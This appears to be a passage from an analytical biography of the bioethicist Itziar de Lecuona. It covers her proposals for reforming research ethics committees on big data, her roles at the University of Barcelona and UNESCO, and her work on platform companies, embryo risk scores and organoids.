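In the guidelines, she argues that neither governments nor companies should have absolute control over personal data, and that both should have to account for how they use it. The article goes further and calls on states to prohibit profit from personal data. Such a ban would need to distinguish clearly between selling patients' records and charging for a tool built with them. She does not make that distinction, although hospitals would need it to know whether their contracts with software companies would be allowed.

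### Are ethics committees the right reviewers?

De Lecuona wants to reform ethics committees, but other researchers have asked whether they should review this kind of research at all. In *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* (2020), Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues analysed 49 guidance documents on big data and found that only 16 addressed ethics committees directly. Those documents commonly recommended wider powers, a better review process, more technical expertise and closer contact with researchers. De Lecuona's guidelines fit this pattern. A few documents questioned whether committees were the right bodies, and some proposed new data boards. Ferretti and colleagues regarded the question as open and noted that universities could set their own requirements, or that journals could reject papers whose authors had not followed certain ethical procedures.

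#### Projects that never reach a committee

In a longer analysis the next year, *Ethics review of big data research*, Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2021) point out that many projects escape review altogether. Even a good list of questions for ethics committees cannot help with those projects. Ferretti and colleagues cite the 2014 "emotional contagion" study by researchers from Facebook and Cornell University. American law did not require an ethics review of the study, partly because the data counted as non-identifiable.

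De Lecuona has a partial reply for Spain. As she notes in the 2020 article, a 2018 Spanish law requires a committee's opinion before researchers use pseudonymised data in biomedical research. If committees follow her advice and stop accepting claims of anonymity without checking them, fewer teams will be able to avoid review by calling their data anonymous. Companies that need a hospital's records or reputation must also deal with the committee. But a company that studies its own users needs neither, and her guidelines offer those users little protection.

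#### Review before the study begins

Ferretti and colleagues also doubt that a single review at the start of a project can work, because nobody can foresee the findings or the later uses of the data at that point. De Lecuona agrees, and wants committees to follow each project through to publication. She also holds that the team must keep the impact assessment up to date.

This would add to the work of committees that she already describes as overloaded, which is one reason she wants separate committees for innovation. Ferretti and colleagues consider a similar idea, a specialised "data review board", but warn that several bodies with overlapping tasks can cause confusion and make it unclear who is responsible. Her proposal that the committees share members would help them communicate, but it does not settle who decides whether a symptom app counts as research or innovation, and a developer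 could choose whichever committee seemed more lenient.

#### Harm to groups

Ferretti and colleagues reviewed 49 documents, all of which mentioned privacy but few of which dealt with fairness. They warn against reducing the ethics of big data to privacy. This criticism applies to de Lecuona's eight checks, most of which come from data protection law. It applies less to her work as a whole, since she repeatedly warns of hidden discrimination and asks committees to look for it.

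De Lecuona relies on the Oviedo Convention's principle of putting the individual first, which also needs some adjustment here. It protects a patient whose record is in the study, but gives less guidance when an algorithm harms a group whose data the researchers never used. Ferretti and colleagues want committees to consider the effects on society and to involve the communities concerned. De Lecuona also calls for public participation in her guidelines, but she addresses this to legislators and leaves it out of the checks for individual projects.

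Ferretti and colleagues conclude that the present system is "still partially capable" of ensuring ethical review. This is more convincing than "outdated and ineffective" and fits de Lecuona's proposals better, since they would give the committees more work, which suggests she thinks they can do it. Her strongest reason for keeping the committees is their legal power to stop a study, which a new data board would lack until parliament granted it.

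## Director, teacher and UNESCO chairholder, 2021–2026

De Lecuona took over María Casado's posts one by one over five years. In 2021, at the UNESCO Chair's annual seminar, Casado announced that de Lecuona, her deputy, would succeed her as director of the Bioethics and Law Observatory, who leads the centre's research projects, seminars and published recommendations. According to the Observatory's notice of the appointment, de Lecuona was already academic secretary of the Faculty of Medicine and Health Sciences. Her University of Barcelona CV also lists a term as secretary of the university's Bioethics Commission in 2021 and 2022.

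### The journal, the Chair and her rank

Casado launched the *Revista de Bioética y Derecho* in 2004. By October 2024 de Lecuona was its editor-in-chief, a post the Observatory also calls director. The journal is free to read, accepts articles in six languages and published three issues in 2023.

One of the editor's newer problems is how to handle articles written with AI. In its October 2024 call for papers, the journal refused to recognise language models as authors and told writers to disclose any use of them in the methods section. In February 2025, de Lecuona spoke at a round table on the ethics of scientific publishing in the age of AI. The journal's November 2025 call was stricter and barred authors from using a model for the final draft or for a large part of the article. The editors reserve the right to run detection software, but a careful author can rewrite a model's text by hand,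 so the rule depends largely on authors' honesty.

UNESCO renewed the university's Chair in Bioethics on 3 February 2026, after an evaluation, and appointed de Lecuona to it. The Bioethics and Law Observatory's pages give both 2025 and 2026 as the end of Casado's term. The later date is more likely, because according to the Observatory's announcement she held the Chair until the renewal. As chairholder, de Lecuona oversees a visiting professor programme, a series of open-access books, and teaching and research networks that reach mainly into Latin America. She also takes over a yearly public seminar on UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics, which she had defended in 2009. The 20th seminar was on new genetic technologies.

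Casado and Manuel Jesús López Baroni, a philosopher of law at Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, are coordinating a special issue of the journal for the declaration's twentieth anniversary. They have invited articles on the commodification of the body and personal data, which has been de Lecuona's subject since 2017.

The Bioethics and Law Observatory listed de Lecuona in its February 2025 seminar programme as *professora agregada*, which its English pages translate as associate professor. Its 2026 team page calls her only "Professor". The page calls Casado and several others "Full Professor", but it also uses plain "Professor" for the biologist Josep Santaló, who was a full professor by 2024. De Lecuona's 2026 title therefore does not necessarily mean that she had been promoted.

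### The Master in Bioethics and Law

De Lecuona took the Master in Bioethics and Law, later joined its coordinating team, and was co-director by April 2023. López Baroni is the other co-director. The Observatory gives both 1994 and 1995 as the year the course began. The 29th edition started in the 2026–27 academic year, so the early editions cannot have been annual.

The course lasts two years and carries 120 European credits, a full-time workload. The university awards the degree in its own name, outside the system of official state master's degrees. According to the Observatorio de Bioética y Derecho's *Memoria Anual 2023* (2023), the intended students include doctors, nurses, biotechnologists, judges, lawyers, journalists, social workers and members of ethics committees. They study established and newer problems in bioethics within a human rights framework, and practise reaching reasoned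 decisions with people from other professions. In January 2023 students came to Barcelona for two weeks of classes, after the pandemic had kept all teaching online for two years.

In 2007 de Lecuona wrote that somebody would have to ask what abilities committee members need. The Master is a practical answer, but a doctor who gives a few hours a month to a hospital committee is unlikely to take a two-year degree, so shorter courses may reach more of the people who review projects. In 2023 de Lecuona took part in training on research integrity for universities, a health-law course at the Barcelona bar association and an international course on organ donation. She also joined an educational session for patients run by the European cirrhosis project DECISION.

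In May 2023 the university gave the Master an award for courses that had run for at least 25 years. For the opening lecture of 2026–27, on 7 October, the Observatory invited Barbara Prainsack of the University of Vienna, who chairs the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. Prainsack argued that just institutions are not enough without solidarity, meaning ties between people beyond family and friends, and that solidarity changes the questions to ask about AI. De Lecuona's work starts from individual rights, so the lecture offered students a different starting point.

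She heads the bioethics research lines of two University of Barcelona doctoral programmes, one in law and political science and the other in medicine and translational research. She also belongs to "Law, Science and Technology", a European doctoral programme that the University of Bologna coordinates under the EU's Erasmus Mundus scheme. One of her doctoral students, Gisela Isabel Fernández Rivas Plata, defended a thesis in September 2023 on how universities can manage research ethics in practice. Fernández Rivas Plata now sits on the Observatory's board and advises the university's Bioethics Commission.

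### The 2023 book and the platform companies

In July 2023, de Lecuona published *Análisis ético-jurídico de la regulación internacional sobre investigación biomédica*, a book on the international rules of biomedical research. She treats the main ethical texts and treaties as a common minimum that all health research must respect, and looks for their gaps and grey areas. She also examines the membership and duties of research ethics committees, traces the history of bioethics, and draws on her years as a reviewer to propose improvements.

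In the introduction, she calls the system for reviewing research "partly obsolete". This is a more moderate and defensible judgement than in 2020, when she called it "outdated and ineffective". The later judgement also fits her method better, because a close reading of the existing texts to establish what committees must examine would be of little use if the whole system had failed.

According to the Observatory's summary, the book's study of the committees' character, membership and functions serves to "confirm" that they are essential to creating knowledge. Legal analysis alone cannot confirm this, and the same limitation applies to her earlier writing.

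In the introduction, De Lecuona returns to her 2020 complaint about dependence on American technology companies. She calls Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft strangers to the research process. She uses the term "platform capitalism" to describe how they supply services in return for access to data, and concludes that the conditions for approving research need rethinking.

Her 2017 chapter presented drug companies as powerful outsiders who tried to claim patients' samples as their property. In the 2023 book, they too depend on the platforms, as do biotechnology companies and health start-ups. A committee that looks only at a study's sponsor may therefore miss the company that stores and processes the data.

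De Lecuona oversimplifies by treating the five companies as having one business model. Google and Facebook earn most of their money from advertising, for which personal data is valuable. A hospital that rents storage from Amazon or Microsoft pays a fee, and the contract can prohibit the provider from using the records. Her point about dependence still holds, because a hospital with no comparable alternative has little power to negotiate the contract and will find it hard to leave if the terms change.

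#### Advice to regulators and health programmes

Two of her newer advisory roles deal with similar questions. The Bioethics and Law Observatory's profile lists her among the experts who advise the European Data Protection Board, the EU body of national data protection authorities that promotes consistent application of the rules. She also sits on the steering committee of Catalonia's programme for advanced and emerging therapies, which belongs to the public Blood and Tissue Bank. Advanced therapies are made from genes, cells or tissues, so the programme must deal with donated human material as well as patient data. The profile gives no starting dates, but neither role was on the Observatory's 2021 list of her posts.

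She also belongs to the research integrity committee at the Bellvitge Biomedical Research Institute, near Barcelona, and to a group on ethics and data protection within Spain's epidemiology society. In May 2023 she took part in a conference that the national data protection and medicines agencies organised on data protection and research ethics committees. Later that month she took part in a lecture on data markets and clinical research.

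### BIOEVAINNOLAW

De Lecuona's own state-funded project began two months after the book appeared. It is about problems that committees still cannot resolve when they review health research and innovation based on AI, genetic technologies and personal data. Spain's science ministry and State Research Agency fund it, with money from the EU's regional development fund. It was planned to run from 1 September 2023 to 31 August 2026. The Observatory also placed Prainsack's October 2026 lecture within the project, which suggests that the work continued past that date.

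Its results include publications, seminars and calls for research. One publication covers equity and the sex and gender perspective in health, which de Lecuona has also worked on with UNESCO. In October 2023, she and three co-authors presented a paper at the Catalan Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference on respect for autonomy throughout the development of machine-learning systems. The audience was largely people who build such systems, whereas most of her earlier writing was for people who review them.

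In 2025 an Ibero-American bioethics congress took the project's title as its theme. Three master's students from Bogotá attended, and their *Informe de pasantía para la maestría en bioética y bioderecho* (Amado Amaya, González Carbonell and Leal Chavarro, 2025) presents an invented case that shows why the project's three subjects are difficult to separate. In the case, a public hospital uses a private company's algorithm to search the genomes of 10,000 consenting patients for signs of future disease. The hospital tells a 34-year-old woman that she may have a variant linked to heart muscle disease, although no clinical geneticist has checked the result. Her insurer learns of the report and raises her premium. She then asks the hospital to delete her data and demands an independent review of the algorithm.

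In the students' story, an ethics committee reviews the case only after the harm is done. Under De Lecuona's 2020 guidelines, some of the questions would have come up earlier, including what the company could do with the data and how patients could withdraw. But none of the guidelines' eight checks directly establishes who must confirm a prediction before a patient hears about it. De Lecuona had dealt with a similar problem on the Hospital Clínic's committee.

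#### Ranking embryos by genetic score

In May 2024 the Opinion Group published a document on polygenic risk scores for human embryos. De Lecuona wrote and coordinated it with Gemma Marfany, professor of genetics at the University of Barcelona. The scores estimate how likely a future child is to develop a condition such as type 2 diabetes or heart disease, or to have a trait such as short stature. Some fertility clinics offer them to parents who want to choose among embryos.

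Some inherited diseases depend on a single gene. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting two faulty copies. A test can show with high certainty which embryos have them. Diabetes is different because many genetic variants each change the risk slightly. To calculate an embryo's risk score, a laboratory counts its copies of each variant, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from studies that compare large numbers of people.

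Marfany and de Lecuona object that nobody knows all the genes involved or how much each contributes, and that the influence of the environment often receives too little attention. Even a score that works in a large population may be of little use to one couple. Suppose a score accounts for 10% of the variation in an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people, so their predicted results would have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.10 × 0.5), or about 3.4 points. The highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing that embryo would bring an expected gain of about four points. The resulting child could easily score below a sibling from an embryo with a lower prediction.

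According to the Bioethics and Law Observatory's summary of the document, many clinics in the United States sell scores for cognitive ability in the same package as tests for single-gene diseases. Marfany and de Lecuona consider this deceptive because including a medically useful test makes a prediction unrelated to disease seem more credible. They describe the practice as "genetic improvement" and see it as part of the wider commodification of the body.

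Their scientific objection will weaken if geneticists find more of the relevant variants and measure their effects better. The objection to genetic improvement would apply even to a perfect score for intelligence. That objection is less persuasive for diabetes or heart disease, since parents who want to avoid a serious illness have much the same aim as those who use a single-gene test. For those diseases, the case against embryo scores rests mainly on how little they predict.

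Spanish law already limits such choices. Amado Amaya and colleagues explain that it allows embryo selection only in selected cases, with official authorisation, to prevent genetic diseases that have no treatment. Type 2 diabetes is treatable and a low intelligence score is not a disease, so neither fits that description. The Observatory says that Spain's 2006 law on assisted reproduction and its 2007 Biomedical Research Act adopted several of the Opinion Group's earlier recommendations. The group therefore has some reason to expect legislators to read its new document.

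#### Research with organoids

On 11 June 2024 de Lecuona's project held a seminar on organoids at the Faculty of Medicine. Organoids are small structures, grown in a laboratory from stem cells or tissue, that reproduce some features of an organ. Daniel Tornero and Sandra Acosta presented their work on brain organoids, and Pau Sancho-Bru spoke about liver organoids.

The discussion added a new case to her argument against promising anonymity, because researchers cannot anonymise some organoid samples. If a laboratory grows a patient's cells to find out which drug might help that patient, it has to know whose cells they are. When a donor has a rare disease, the diagnosis itself may identify them because so few people have it.

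Brain organoids also raise the question of what protection they might need themselves. Data protection law does not cover this, and the usual consent rules protect only the donor of the cells. Participants debated what properties might emerge as the cells form neural networks. Joan Serrano, who works with the Observatory, had spoken in September 2023 about how to assess consciousness in such organoids. A committee needs some view on whether an organoid could have experiences before it can decide how to protect it.

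The participants also considered the incomplete regulation of stem cells and of biobanks that store organoids. They saw a possible benefit in using fewer laboratory animals. The Observatory reported that agreed terms and definitions would be essential. If a protocol describes a network of living human neurons simply as a "tissue sample", a committee may not realise it should ask about more than consent and storage.

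#### Committees in universities

De Lecuona and José Luis Molina coordinated the journal's June 2025 issue on university research committees as part of BIOEVAINNOLAW. The journal issued the call for papers in October 2024. Both coordinators sat on such committees, so they were asking for studies of a system they took part in.

Their call describes "a time of unprecedented ethical and legal hyper-regulation" in which old problems of review persist. They also complain that university committees lack clear rules. Both can be true, because a researcher who collects personal data can have many legal duties while the committee reviewing the project has few instructions.

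The gap is widest outside medicine. De Lecuona and Molina point out in the call that the law has not required ethics review in the social sciences, the humanities or engineering, although research there can also harm people. An engineering department might, for example, build behavioural profiles from phone data. They wanted articles on such profiling and on the low-paid digital workers who support some research. They also asked who should be responsible for reviewing innovation projects, a question De Lecuona still treated as open in 2024, four years after she had proposed separate innovation committees.
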